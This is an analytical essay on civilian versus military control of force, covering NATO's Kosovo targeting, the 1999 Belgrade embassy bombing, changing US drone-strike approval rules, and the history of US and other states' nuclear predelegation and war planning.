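Johnson answered to one electorate, but NATO had to keep 19 governments together when it bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to stop its attacks on ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's investigative agency, examines how this affected the campaign. Before the bombing started on 24 March, the allies had approved only about 50 targets. They expected to hit these within two days, but the campaign lasted 78 days. None of these initial targets was in central Belgrade, because the allies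 did not want to appear to be making war on the Yugoslav people.

Allied governments reviewed many individual targets for likely civilian casualties and political sensitivity rather than leaving them to the commander. Of 778 fixed targets that the commanding general approved, 495 (about 64 per cent) also needed approval from someone above him, which often took another two weeks. More than 150 targets were still waiting when the war ended. Later in the campaign the general gained authority to approve mobile targets, and fixed ones where planners expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties.

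Piecemeal approval sometimes kept a strike from achieving its military purpose. One official described a plan to shut down an oil refinery by hitting several points at once. Reviewers approved only some of them, so the attack did not fully disable the plant. Some senior officials told GAO that political concerns had made the campaign two to three times longer than necessary, and others thought the slow start had increased the total damage to Yugoslavia.

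GAO relied heavily on more than 50 interviews with leaders of the operation, many of them officers whose choices the governments had overruled. Their estimates are informed opinions about a war that nobody fought. Other senior officials doubted that the allies would have started if some of them had expected almost three months of bombing. GAO itself thought the departures from doctrine may have kept the alliance united. *Kosovo After-Action Review*, by the defence secretary, William Cohen, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Henry Shelton (1999), called the operation "an overwhelming success". If the choice in March was between a restricted campaign and none, having the alliance at all meant accepting the weeks that reviewers added.

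### The wrong building in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999 an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The crew hit their assigned target, which everyone in the chain of command believed was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought military supplies.

The agency was the only target that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) nominated in the whole campaign, its director, George Tenet, told Congress (Zakaria, 1999, *CIA Picked One NATO Target, Led To Embassy Hit*). An intelligence officer had the target's street address but needed coordinates for the bombs. He estimated its position from known addresses on other streets, assuming that the numbers ran the same way on the target's street. They ran differently, and the target was about 300 metres from the position he had worked out. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade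 Chinese Embassy Bombing* (CIA, 1999) says that the armed forces teach this technique for locating distant or inaccessible places, and that nobody should use it for aerial targeting because it gives only an approximate position.

Later reviews could have caught the error, but they drew on the same information. Participants in three CIA meetings discussed the nomination without asking how the officer had found the building. Military reviewers checked the coordinates against a database where an analyst had already entered them. The no-strike list still gave the embassy's pre-1996 location, about four miles away. Staff then assessed the danger to nearby civilians and found no embassy.

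One intelligence officer suspected a mistake. On 4 May he telephoned a colleague in Naples and said he believed the agency was a block away from the target. He found more evidence that evening, but left for training before he could pass it on. When he came back on 7 May, he learned the strike was set for that night. By the time he reached another officer in Naples, the bomber was on its way, and no one senior enough to stop it had heard his doubts.

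It is less certain how high up the government the target went. Thomas Pickering's official explanation to the Chinese government, *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), said that the file "mistakenly received no additional examination outside of the Defense Department". According to Code and Dagger's *On This Day 1999*, the New York Times reported the next year that it had obtained a target summary sent to President Bill Clinton, which also misidentified the building. Both accounts could be true if the White House received the summary but nobody there checked the location. Senior American and NATO planners did approve the target, as the Los Angeles Times' *CIA 'Nominated' Target NATO Mistakenly Hit* reported within days.

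High-level approval was bound to be weak protection against this mistake. A president can judge whether a supply agency is worth bombing, but he cannot tell from a summary whether the building in the photograph is the right one. Someone who had visited the embassy or checked the Belgrade telephone directory could have caught the error. The case does not support leaving everything to commanders and intelligence officers either, since they made the error and missed it. It also shows why politicians worry about individual targets. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, Clinton apologised, and the United States paid $28 million for the damage and another $4.5 million to the victims.

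### Who approves a drone strike

Since 2013 American presidents have repeatedly changed the rules for killing suspected terrorists outside recognised war zones, in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. According to a leaked study of strikes in 2011 and 2012, described in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, the procedure already required approval from seven decision makers, including the president. Two independent kinds of intelligence had to confirm that the suspect belonged to a listed group, and one dissent stopped the operation. The Intercept, which published the study, reported that presidential approval took 58 days on average. Requiring so many approvals spreads the blame for a mistake, but it leaves little chance of striking someone who appears only briefly.

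President Barack Obama's guidance of May 2013 required "near certainty" that the suspect was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians. The suspect also had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans. Officials from several departments reviewed each proposal, and the president decided when they disagreed or when the suspect was an American.

In 2017 President Donald Trump dropped the requirement of an imminent threat to Americans and ended routine White House review of each strike. His administration approved rules for each country and let commanders decide on strikes within them. President Joe Biden suspended that system on taking office in 2021. His October 2022 policy required the president's approval before forces could add anyone to the list of people they might kill. A defence official told CBS News that Biden's rules closely copied those of Obama's second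 term.

Hegseth signed a directive in February 2025 that shifted authority back towards commanders. It allows senior officers to strike members of designated terrorist groups without White House approval, according to Military Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). Officers had complained that they lost time-sensitive targets because Biden's White House was too involved. A National Security Council spokesman blamed "Biden-era bureaucracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025). A defence official who spoke to CBS News expected the new rules to weaken terrorist groups faster, but also to raise the risk of mistakes and civilian deaths.

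Civilians made all four changes, so a general who approves a strike under the 2025 rules is still under civilian control. It is harder to tell from the changes which system works better, because the wars in Yemen and Somalia changed over the same years and each administration altered the standards for choosing targets along with the level of approval. If strikes or civilian deaths rise after 2025, looser standards could be the cause even if the change in who approves strikes made no difference.

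Delegating authority to commanders also makes the checks around them more important. The Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022, and Congress later required such a programme by law. In a May 2026 report on the plan's implementation, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that officials had begun to shut the programme down despite the legal requirement, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Commanders were gaining authority over strikes while losing some of the staff and procedures meant to help them use it carefully.

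### The second strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that officials said was carrying drugs. The first strike left two survivors clinging to the wreckage, and a second killed them. The law of war protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, so the question of who ordered the second strike quickly became one of possible criminal responsibility.

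In late November The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had given a spoken order to "kill everybody", which led the admiral in charge to order a follow-up strike. News From The States' *Hegseth denies he was present* (2025) reports both this account and Hegseth's response. Hegseth said he had watched the first strike live, gone to another meeting and learned of the second a couple of hours later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth didn't 'stick around' to see Bradley carry out second boat strike*.

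Hegseth ordered the first strike and Admiral Frank Bradley ordered the second. The White House publicly attributed the second order to Bradley and said he had acted within his authority, according to PBS News' *Hegseth says he didn't stick around after giving order*. On 4 December Bradley told lawmakers he had received no order to kill everyone on board, and leading members of both parties confirmed he had said this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Admiral Denies 'Kill All' Order in Boat Strike, Lawmakers Say* (2025).

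Bradley's testimony weakens the Post's account of the spoken order, but he gave it in a closed briefing while his own conduct was under investigation. It also leaves open what Hegseth originally ordered him to achieve. Under mission command, a subordinate is supposed to act on the purpose he has been given, and destroying a boat and its cargo is a different purpose from killing its crew. WCCB Charlotte's *Admiral tells lawmakers there was no 'kill them all' order* (2025) reported that Republican leaders in the Senate promised a full inquiry.

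Hegseth could have supervised the whole operation by live video, but he left before its most consequential decision. He could then defend that decision as correct while saying that someone else had made it. Huntington's bargain depends on civilians answering for the aims they set, and it is hard to hold them accountable when those aims are vague or unrecorded.

### When the means change the stakes

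Huntington's critics reject his separation of military operations from politics. Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) argues that all war is political and suggests that his influence helps to explain American failures in long counterinsurgencies, wars against rebels who depend on the local population. This may overstate the influence of one book, but the objection to his distinction is strong. A commander who bombs a Soviet ship in Haiphong to interrupt supplies may also bring another nuclear power into the war. In a counterinsurgency, a raid that kills a family by mistake can turn a village against the government the raid was meant to protect.

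Defenders of delegation can argue that leaders usually know beforehand which categories of target and weapon are likely to change the stakes, as with the boundaries Schelling described. Leaders can keep those decisions and leave the rest to commanders. They can also tell commanders what they fear. An officer who knows that the president wants above all to keep China out of the war can recognise a dangerous target that is not on any list.

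This arrangement still needs supervision, as MacArthur's advance towards the Chinese border showed. Leaders who delegate therefore need prompt reports of what commanders are doing and must be willing to take authority back. A list of sensitive categories also cannot protect against a mistake like the one in Belgrade, where the file described an embassy as a supply office. Presidential approval would have helped only if the president had consulted someone who knew the city, and commanders could have consulted such a person without him.

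## The case for delegating nuclear authority in advance

In a conventional war, the case for delegation rests on what commanders know and how fast they can act. Nuclear predelegation is mainly a precaution against an attack that kills the president or cuts him off from his forces. A government preparing for this has to decide in peacetime who would act for him and under what conditions.

### Always, never and civilian control

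Governments want their nuclear weapons to always work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack. They also want the weapons to never go off by accident or because an officer acts without permission. Peter Feaver called the conflict between these aims the *always/never dilemma*.

Measures that keep nuclear weapons ready for use tend to weaken safeguards against unauthorized launch, and the reverse is also true. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux compares a state that keeps its weapons fully assembled with one that stores the parts separately. Assembled weapons can be used quickly, but little prevents a frightened or disobedient crew from launching them. Storing the parts separately prevents such a launch, but an enemy may destroy them before anyone can put them together.

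Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more closely than conventional ones. Preventing unauthorised use is not enough to meet it. If a president authorises a general in advance to retaliate and the general follows instructions exactly, the use is authorised, but a soldier has made the most important decision of the war. If only the president can release the weapons, civilians have full control while he lives, but the weapons may be useless once he is dead.

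### When nobody can give the order

A *decapitation* attack disables a nuclear force by killing its leaders or cutting their communications. The American president can order nuclear use without anyone's consent, an arrangement called sole authority, so an enemy could delay that order by killing or isolating one person. Even a president who survived would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, review the options and decide, according to analysts' estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

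Delay is most dangerous for weapons close to the enemy, because their commanders may believe they must fire the weapons or lose them. Soviet commanders in Cuba could have faced this pressure in 1962 if American troops had landed.

Feaver and Geers compare predelegation with two ways of replacing a dead president. The law of succession passes his powers to the vice-president, the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then members of the cabinet. An attack on Washington could kill many of them, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Alternatively, military command could pass automatically from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the most senior officers. This might be quicker, but civilian leaders would probably refuse to give the armed forces so much power, and the Supreme Court might find it unconstitutional. If communications failed,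 recovered and failed again, several people might also believe they were in command.

A president who delegates nuclear authority in advance can make the conditions for using it as narrow as he likes, and he can take back control as soon as communications recover. Predelegation also costs almost nothing compared with a communications network built to survive every possible attack.

Predelegation may also help deter an attack. An enemy who expects the American arsenal to be useless once the president is dead has a reason to try to kill him, and predelegation removes that reason if the enemy knows about it. But publishing the details could help the enemy defeat the arrangement. The United States kept its instructions secret for decades, so they could deter Soviet leaders only to the extent that those leaders suspected they existed.

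To act when all contact with Washington is lost, a commander needs everything required for a valid launch order, including any codes. The danger is that he could then issue an unauthorised order that looked genuine to everyone below him. Feaver and Geers consider this risk tolerable if commanders act with complete integrity, but they do not dismiss it. An honest commander may also judge the situation differently from a politician. He may want to save an army about to be overrun, while a president might accept its loss to keep the war from spreading.

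### What Eisenhower authorised

President Dwight Eisenhower first delegated nuclear authority for air defence. In April 1956 he authorised the use of nuclear weapons under specified conditions against aircraft attacking the United States, its territories or the zones off its coasts. War plans envisaged using thousands of these weapons against Soviet bombers, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). Feaver and Geers explain that the case for delegation is strongest for air defence, because missile crews have little time to fire and the warheads explode mainly over North America, which puts less pressure on the enemy to escalate than explosions on its own soil.

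On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much wider authorisation. It added defence against attack by sea, defence of American forces abroad and in international waters, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. It was not to take effect until Eisenhower had approved detailed instructions drafted by the Pentagon and agreed to by the State Department, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, in which James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, analysed a draft in 1958. Eisenhower approved a version in early 1959, and officials revised it until May 1960.

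The authority went to a small group of the most senior officers, including the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and the commanders in Europe and the Atlantic. The 1957 text allowed it to extend down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. Eisenhower was uneasy about delegating that far down. In June 1958 he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", according to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). That December he wanted to ensure that nobody passed the authority down to an officer such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without specific presidential approval, the National Security Archive notes.

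The instructions applied when there was clearly no time for the president or his successor to decide. They excluded minor clashes. An attack abroad or at sea counted only if it was made on major American forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective", according to the National Security Archive (2001). A conventional attack could meet this test, so if Soviet-led armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used them first.

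Lay found other weak points in the 1958 draft. It defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat, but gave as one example a single submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port. It also allowed an officer to assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, although it might have belonged to a country in the Middle East. The draft permitted strikes on attacking forces inside Soviet territory, and Lay warned that with long-range weapons this might amount to retaliation against the Soviet Union itself.

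Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States required the president's order unless he and the Pentagon could no longer communicate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required the head of Strategic Air Command to make sure that nobody assumed the delegated authority "through accident or misinformation", and stated that it would lapse once contact was possible again. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to use every available means to find out whether an attack had occurred. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible.

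This test is worrying because a technical failure can also cut communications. Much of the memorandum remains classified, and it may contain further checks. The Atlantic commander also had to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, a precaution that cannot work for missiles because they cannot be recalled.

Eisenhower tightened the wording himself and told the Pentagon to brief the commanders so that they would all understand it the same way. His confidence in them was open to question. Feaver and Geers recount that in 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The declassified instructions did not allow a commander to strike first on that basis.

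The instructions also made the use of nuclear weapons from or on a friendly country's territory subject to any agreement with its government. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allies would learn of the instructions and try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces. When officials discussed this in June 1958, Eisenhower cited Clausewitz's view of war as a political act and said that civil authorities would naturally seek control.

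### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

According to Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), John F. Kennedy learned of the arrangements on 19 January 1961, the day before he took office, when an Eisenhower aide showed him the book containing them. Kennedy left them in force. In March 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version that he understood to be basically the same.

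During that year's election campaign Johnson publicly denied that commanders held any such authority. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, advised him to address the subject in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but he did not correct the denial. On 23 September Bundy described four emergencies in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964):

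| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | None, if the delay would let the attack succeed | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | None, if the delay would let the attack succeed | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
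| Major assault on major American forces abroad or at sea | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | Hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

The arrangement gave commanders the most freedom where the explosions would be farthest from cities. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was much less serious if they hit only military forces. But the last row is a large exception, because a general whose army was collapsing could decide that he had no time to find the president, and then start a nuclear war in the middle of Europe. The ban on attacking the Soviet Union would have limited that war only if Soviet leaders had also chosen to limit it.

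Johnson substantially changed the orders in October 1968. Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford told him that if the president was dead or missing, the existing orders required "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China", according to *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968). They required this even if the attack was small or accidental, or if only one of the two countries was responsible. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the old orders "dangerous". The new instructions allowed a limited response against one country, and they called for a conventional response to a conventional attack, where the old orders had planned a nuclear one.

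Bundy's summary had named only the Soviet Union as the target of retaliation. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, infers that the 1964 instructions did not explicitly spare China. If so, Johnson may have misunderstood for four years what he had authorised. The Joint Chiefs supported the change in 1968, so in this case senior officers helped narrow their own authority.

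The government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of these provisions in 1976. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cited unnamed sources who said that elements of predelegation still existed, but no public document settles whether they did. A 1975 study for Congress, *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, concluded that the president could legally delegate his authority to officers in the chain of command "virtually without limitation".

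### Coded locks

An officer may be physically able to use a nuclear weapon without having the authority to do so. In *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, a 1977 newspaper report, Daniel Ellsberg described a major he had questioned at Kunsan in South Korea. In 1960 the major had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, about 70 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He felt he could order them to attack targets in Russia and China. This is Ellsberg's memory of what another man believed, and it does not show that the major had permission, but he did have the aircraft and the bombs, which had no coded locks.

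A *permissive action link* is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm without the right code, and modern versions allow only a few attempts. In 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons assigned to NATO in Europe, many of them at bases American soldiers shared with allied forces. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, an essay on nuclear command, control and communications, Narang (2019) notes that someone with enough time might bypass a lock. The locks can therefore delay unauthorised use but not rule it out.

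The lock lets a government give soldiers a weapon without giving them the ability to use it. Feaver and Geers point out that this conflicts with predelegation, because a commander who has lost contact with Washington cannot ask for the code and must already have it. But a government can choose who holds the codes. If a senior general has them and the crews under him do not, the general can act after Washington is destroyed, while a major on a distant airfield still cannot act alone. If every crew keeps the code in its own safe, the lock does little to prevent unauthorized use.

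Organisations can also defeat a lock by the way they use it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force later denied ever using such a code.

### When commanders gain the ability to fire

Scholars have usually divided nuclear states into two groups. Under *assertive* control, central leaders keep the ability to use the weapons, and under *delegative* control, commanders have it. Narang objects that every state must eventually hand over this ability, because somebody has to fire the weapon, so the useful question is when. Arceneaux agrees and redefines the terms by timing. Delegative states hand over the ability in peacetime, and assertive states wait until late in a crisis. He adds a third category, *conditional* control, for states that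 hand it over early in a crisis.

Narang places the Cold War United States and Britain's submarines among the peacetime delegators, Pakistan and North Korea in the early-crisis group, and China in the late-crisis group. South Africa planned to reveal or test one of its six bombs in the middle of a war to obtain American help, and might never have given its forces a usable weapon. China's classification is less certain than it was in 2019, because it has since built hundreds of missile silos and, according to the Pentagon, is working towards launching missiles on warning of an attack.

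Britain gives its submarine crews the ability to fire but tries to keep the decision with the prime minister, even after his or her death. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the four submarines that carry Trident nuclear missiles. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The historian Peter Hennessy has described the prime minister's likely choices as retaliating, not retaliating, putting the submarine under an ally's command or leaving the decision to the commander. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

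These *letters of last resort* differ from most predelegation because a prime minister can secretly order the crew not to fire. An enemy cannot know which order the letter contains, so the submarine may deter an attack even if the order is not to retaliate. The commander has to judge from the sea whether Britain has ceased to function. According to Hennessy, one test is whether the BBC's Radio 4 is still broadcasting. As Narang notes, the submarine carries everything needed to launch its missiles, so the arrangement depends on the crew's discipline.

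The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called *Perimeter*, often known as the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in detail in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on the recollections of Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it. In a crisis, Soviet leaders could activate the system and give conditional permission to retaliate. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes and shocks in the ground, while the system checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, the decision passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These rockets would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

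On this account, machines gathered the evidence and transmitted the order, using sensors and fixed rules rather than artificial intelligence, but the leaders decided whether to activate the system and the duty officers decided whether to launch the rockets. Some former Soviet officials told American interviewers in the 1990s that the system could launch automatically, without the duty officers, while Yarynich insisted that its designers had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service, but its present design is secret.

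Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to prevent a hasty launch. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This benefit does not depend on the enemy knowing about the system. But the duty officers would have had to decide from instrument readings and a dead telephone line whether to launch a strike that could kill millions.

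Pakistan relies on changing its nuclear posture during a crisis. By most accounts, it keeps warheads separate from missiles and under central control in peacetime, which protects them from extremists and disobedient officers. But its strategy is to use nuclear weapons first if India's larger army breaks through. Narang expects that if Indian forces mobilised, Pakistan would assemble its short-range Nasr missiles and send them towards the front, where there might be few if any physical controls to stop a battery from firing. The rules might still require an order from the National Command Authority, Pakistan's highest nuclear body.

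Arceneaux explains such choices by the threats a government faces. A stronger neighbour encourages a government to delegate, because the enemy might otherwise win before the order arrived. The danger of a coup or rebellion encourages it to keep control at the centre. A government that faces both threats, as Pakistan's does, compromises by delegating early in a crisis. The explanation fits Pakistan well, but Arceneaux tests it in detail on only three countries. He also warns that, under this compromise, India might mistake defensive preparations for an attack and strike first, and Pakistan's leaders would lose control of the weapons just when misjudgement was most likely.

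India has less need to delegate early because its declared policy is to use nuclear weapons mainly in retaliation. In 2003 it announced that only a political council chaired by the prime minister could authorise their use, and that it had approved alternative chains of command for retaliation, but it did not say who was in them. Narang thinks that India may still give its forces the ability to fire early in a crisis. This is harder to avoid with its missile submarines, which can retaliate while on patrol only if they have their warheads on board.

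### An invented example

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose central command has a 0.6 chance of surviving an enemy attack, and each commander with delegated authority has a 0.3 chance. Suppose also that each of these commanders has a 0.0001 chance per year of using nuclear weapons without authority, and that all these events are independent.

Retaliation is impossible only if the attack disables central command, which has a probability of 0.4, and every delegated commander, each with a probability of 0.7. With *n* commanders, the chance that someone can still order retaliation is therefore:

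1 − 0.4 × 0.7ⁿ

Over twenty years, *n* commanders serve 20*n* years between them, and each of those years has a 0.9999 chance of passing without unauthorised use. The chance of at least one unauthorised use is therefore:

1 − 0.9999²⁰ⁿ

| Delegated commanders | Chance that retaliation is possible | Risk of unauthorised use over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | About 0 |
| 5 | 0.93 | About 1 per cent |
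| 20 | 0.9997 | About 4 per cent |

The first five commanders raise the chance of retaliation by 33 percentage points. The next fifteen add fewer than seven points, because each matters only if everyone else is out of action. But each new commander adds nearly the same risk, about 0.2 percentage points over twenty years. On these numbers, a government that wants some delegation should keep the group small, as Eisenhower tried to do.

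The chance of retaliation matters only if an enemy attacks, while the risk of unauthorised use is present every year, so delegation is worthwhile mainly if it makes an attack less likely. If an unauthorised launch would be as disastrous as an enemy attack, delegating authority to five commanders would have to reduce the chance of an attack over twenty years by about one percentage point to offset the added risk, and nobody can measure such a change with confidence.

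The assumption of independence makes delegation look more reliable than it is. An enemy who attacks Washington will probably attack the commanders' headquarters too. If one attack in ten disabled everyone, the chance of retaliation could not exceed 0.9, however many commanders held authority. A single false warning could also reach all the commanders and lead several to fire. The example also leaves out honest mistakes. A commander who wrongly concludes that Washington has been destroyed may be following his instructions, so his launch would not count as unauthorised.

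### Forces that can wait for an order

A government can also make its leaders, weapons and communications harder to destroy. In the invented example, raising central command's chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.95 would increase the chance of retaliation slightly more than appointing five commanders would, without adding the risk that one of them might use nuclear weapons without authorisation.

Submarines removed much of the pressure to fire quickly, because a president with missiles at sea does not have to use them before the enemy's warheads land. A US Navy study in the 1950s concluded that a nuclear-powered submarine was the only missile launcher sure to survive in small numbers, as Burr recounts in his history of the American nuclear posture. But the person who orders a launch is still vulnerable. If nobody can reach the crew, the government again has to choose between a force that does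 not fire and one that can fire on its own authority.

The United States therefore spent heavily on communications. From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command kept a command aircraft in the air at all times with a general on board, and other aircraft relayed orders to submarines. Presidents Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan also developed plans to keep enough people in the line of succession alive for a civilian to take charge. These plans may have replaced predelegation, according to Burr's 2012 account, but whether they did is not public either.

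Feaver and Geers doubt that any network could withstand every possible attack at an acceptable price. Nobody can test one in a real nuclear war, and confidence in it may be misplaced. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that the American military's methods for estimating reliability may lead commanders to overestimate their ability to control their forces under nuclear attack.

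A state can also give up the weapons that most need advance authority. The United States retired its nuclear air-defence weapons in the 1980s, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew its ground-launched short-range weapons from overseas. These weapons had the least time to fire or the greatest risk of capture. For a rich country with submarines at sea, the remaining case for predelegation is fairly narrow. It covers an attack that kills the president and destroys every means a successor could use to send an order.

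Pakistan cannot easily follow this course. It has less money for submarines and protected communications, but its strategy is at least as great an obstacle. A state that intends only to retaliate can wait days for a surviving leader to give the order. But Pakistan threatens to stop an advancing army with short-range nuclear weapons, and that threat requires usable weapons near the front before the army arrives.

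## Two criticisms of presidential control of nuclear weapons

Apart from any authority delegated in advance, only the president can order American forces to use nuclear weapons. Some critics think this gives him less control than it appears to, because military planners decide what a nuclear attack would consist of long before he decides whether to order one. Others think it gives him too much control, because nobody can lawfully stop him if he judges badly. Both criticisms could be right, since the first is about years of planning and the second is about a decision that might take minutes.

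### The war plan of 1961

In the 1950s Strategic Air Command and the regional commanders each drew up nuclear war plans, often for the same targets. In February 1960 President Eisenhower approved a common approach. The United States would attack a mixture of military and urban-industrial targets, with at least a 75 per cent chance of getting a weapon to each one. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, directed the joint staff that turned this approach into the Single Integrated Operational Plan for 1962, or SIOP-62, which took effect in April 1961.

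President Kennedy received a briefing on the nuclear war plan in September 1961, and the text survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). The planners had chosen 3,729 installations from more than 80,000 potential targets. One weapon can destroy several installations close together, so 1,060 aiming points covered them all. Forces on alert could attack at once with 1,685 weapons, and the full force could use 3,267 if it had at least 14 hours to prepare. The government expected the plan to kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

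The 14 options in SIOP-62 differed in how long the forces had to prepare, not in the attack's purpose. Kennedy could withhold strikes on the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies, except those on their defences, and he could order his forces not to attack cities directly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned him that such limits carried "grave risks". The plan was "designed for execution as a whole", and nobody could rework it quickly once the order had gone out. Later bombers depended on the damage done by earlier ones, and most weapons held back might not survive to be used later. Many of the roughly 800 military aiming points were near cities, so Soviet leaders might mistake an attack on military targets for a total one. Fallout would kill many millions of people in either case.

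Some of these objections were sound, since a bomber left on its runway in a nuclear war was in danger. But an attack on military targets would have looked like a total attack partly because the planners had chosen so many targets near cities.

### What presidents asked for and what they got

Kennedy and his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, wanted several separate attacks of different sizes. The planners added options short of total war to the next plan, SIOP-63, but few people took them seriously, according to *A Sobering Duty*, Kos and Gibbons's (2025) history of how presidents have handled their nuclear authority. An exception for "military necessity" also left Strategic Air Command plenty of freedom. Outsiders cannot check how far the target list changed, because the government still withheld the number of aiming points when it released a history of SIOP-63, as the National Security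 Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) notes.

The war plan still included its most destructive options when the Joint Staff reviewed it in June 1964. One was a strike meant to remove the Soviet Union "from the category of a major industrial power" and destroy it as a "viable" society. The National Security Archive (2018) interprets the review as evidence that policymakers continued to accept such attacks. McNamara had been secretary of defense for more than three years by then, so the planners were not solely responsible.

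When officers briefed President Nixon, the most limited option they could offer used 1,750 nuclear weapons. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, asked how anyone could rationally decide to kill 80 million people. In January 1974, five years after taking office, Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), ordering the armed forces to prepare "limited employment options". In April, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger issued detailed instructions requiring plans for limited and regional attacks. According to Kos and Gibbons, the new war plan appeared in 1976 without any limited options. Many Pentagon officials had doubted the idea from the start, fearing that a limited strike would escalate anyway, that it would damage relations with allies, and that having such options would make a president more willing to use them.

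President Carter tried again in July 1980 with Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which called for a plan "with flexible sub-options". The Pentagon produced the detailed instructions just as he was leaving office, and President Reagan replaced them with his own guidance in October 1981. Desmond Ball, an Australian scholar of nuclear strategy, estimated in *Targeting for Strategic Deterrence* (1983) that the list of potential targets had meanwhile kept growing, from about 25,000 in 1974 to about 40,000.

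Franklin Miller, a civilian who became director of strategic forces policy in the Pentagon in 1981, saw that the targeting did not match the guidance. He could do little about it until 1985, when his office took over targeting policy. In Miller's account, which Kos and Gibbons quote, a civilian who wanted information about the plan had to send a request through an assistant secretary and the Joint Staff to the planners in Nebraska. The reply took months and was always that the secretary's office had "no need to know". Miller was a party to this dispute, but his explanation fits what had happened to the earlier directives. His team eventually obtained limited options for Reagan.

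Under Dick Cheney, secretary of defense from 1989, Miller's team reviewed the target list from scratch, asking which targets the guidance required. They concluded that the United States needed 3,500 strategic weapons, far fewer than it had and fewer than the 6,000 that the START I arms treaty of 1991 would allow under its counting rules. The review eliminated thousands of targets. Some of that reduction may reflect the end of the Cold War rather than earlier excess, because the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe was collapsing while the team worked.

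### Why the target list outlasted the guidance

Presidential guidance describes what an attack should achieve, and other people decide which targets and weapons would achieve it. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study of American launch authority, the secretary of defense turns the president's guidance into more detailed instructions, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turns those into directions for commanders. Planners at Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces, then select the targets and match weapons to them. Each step leaves room for choices that greatly affect the size of the attack.

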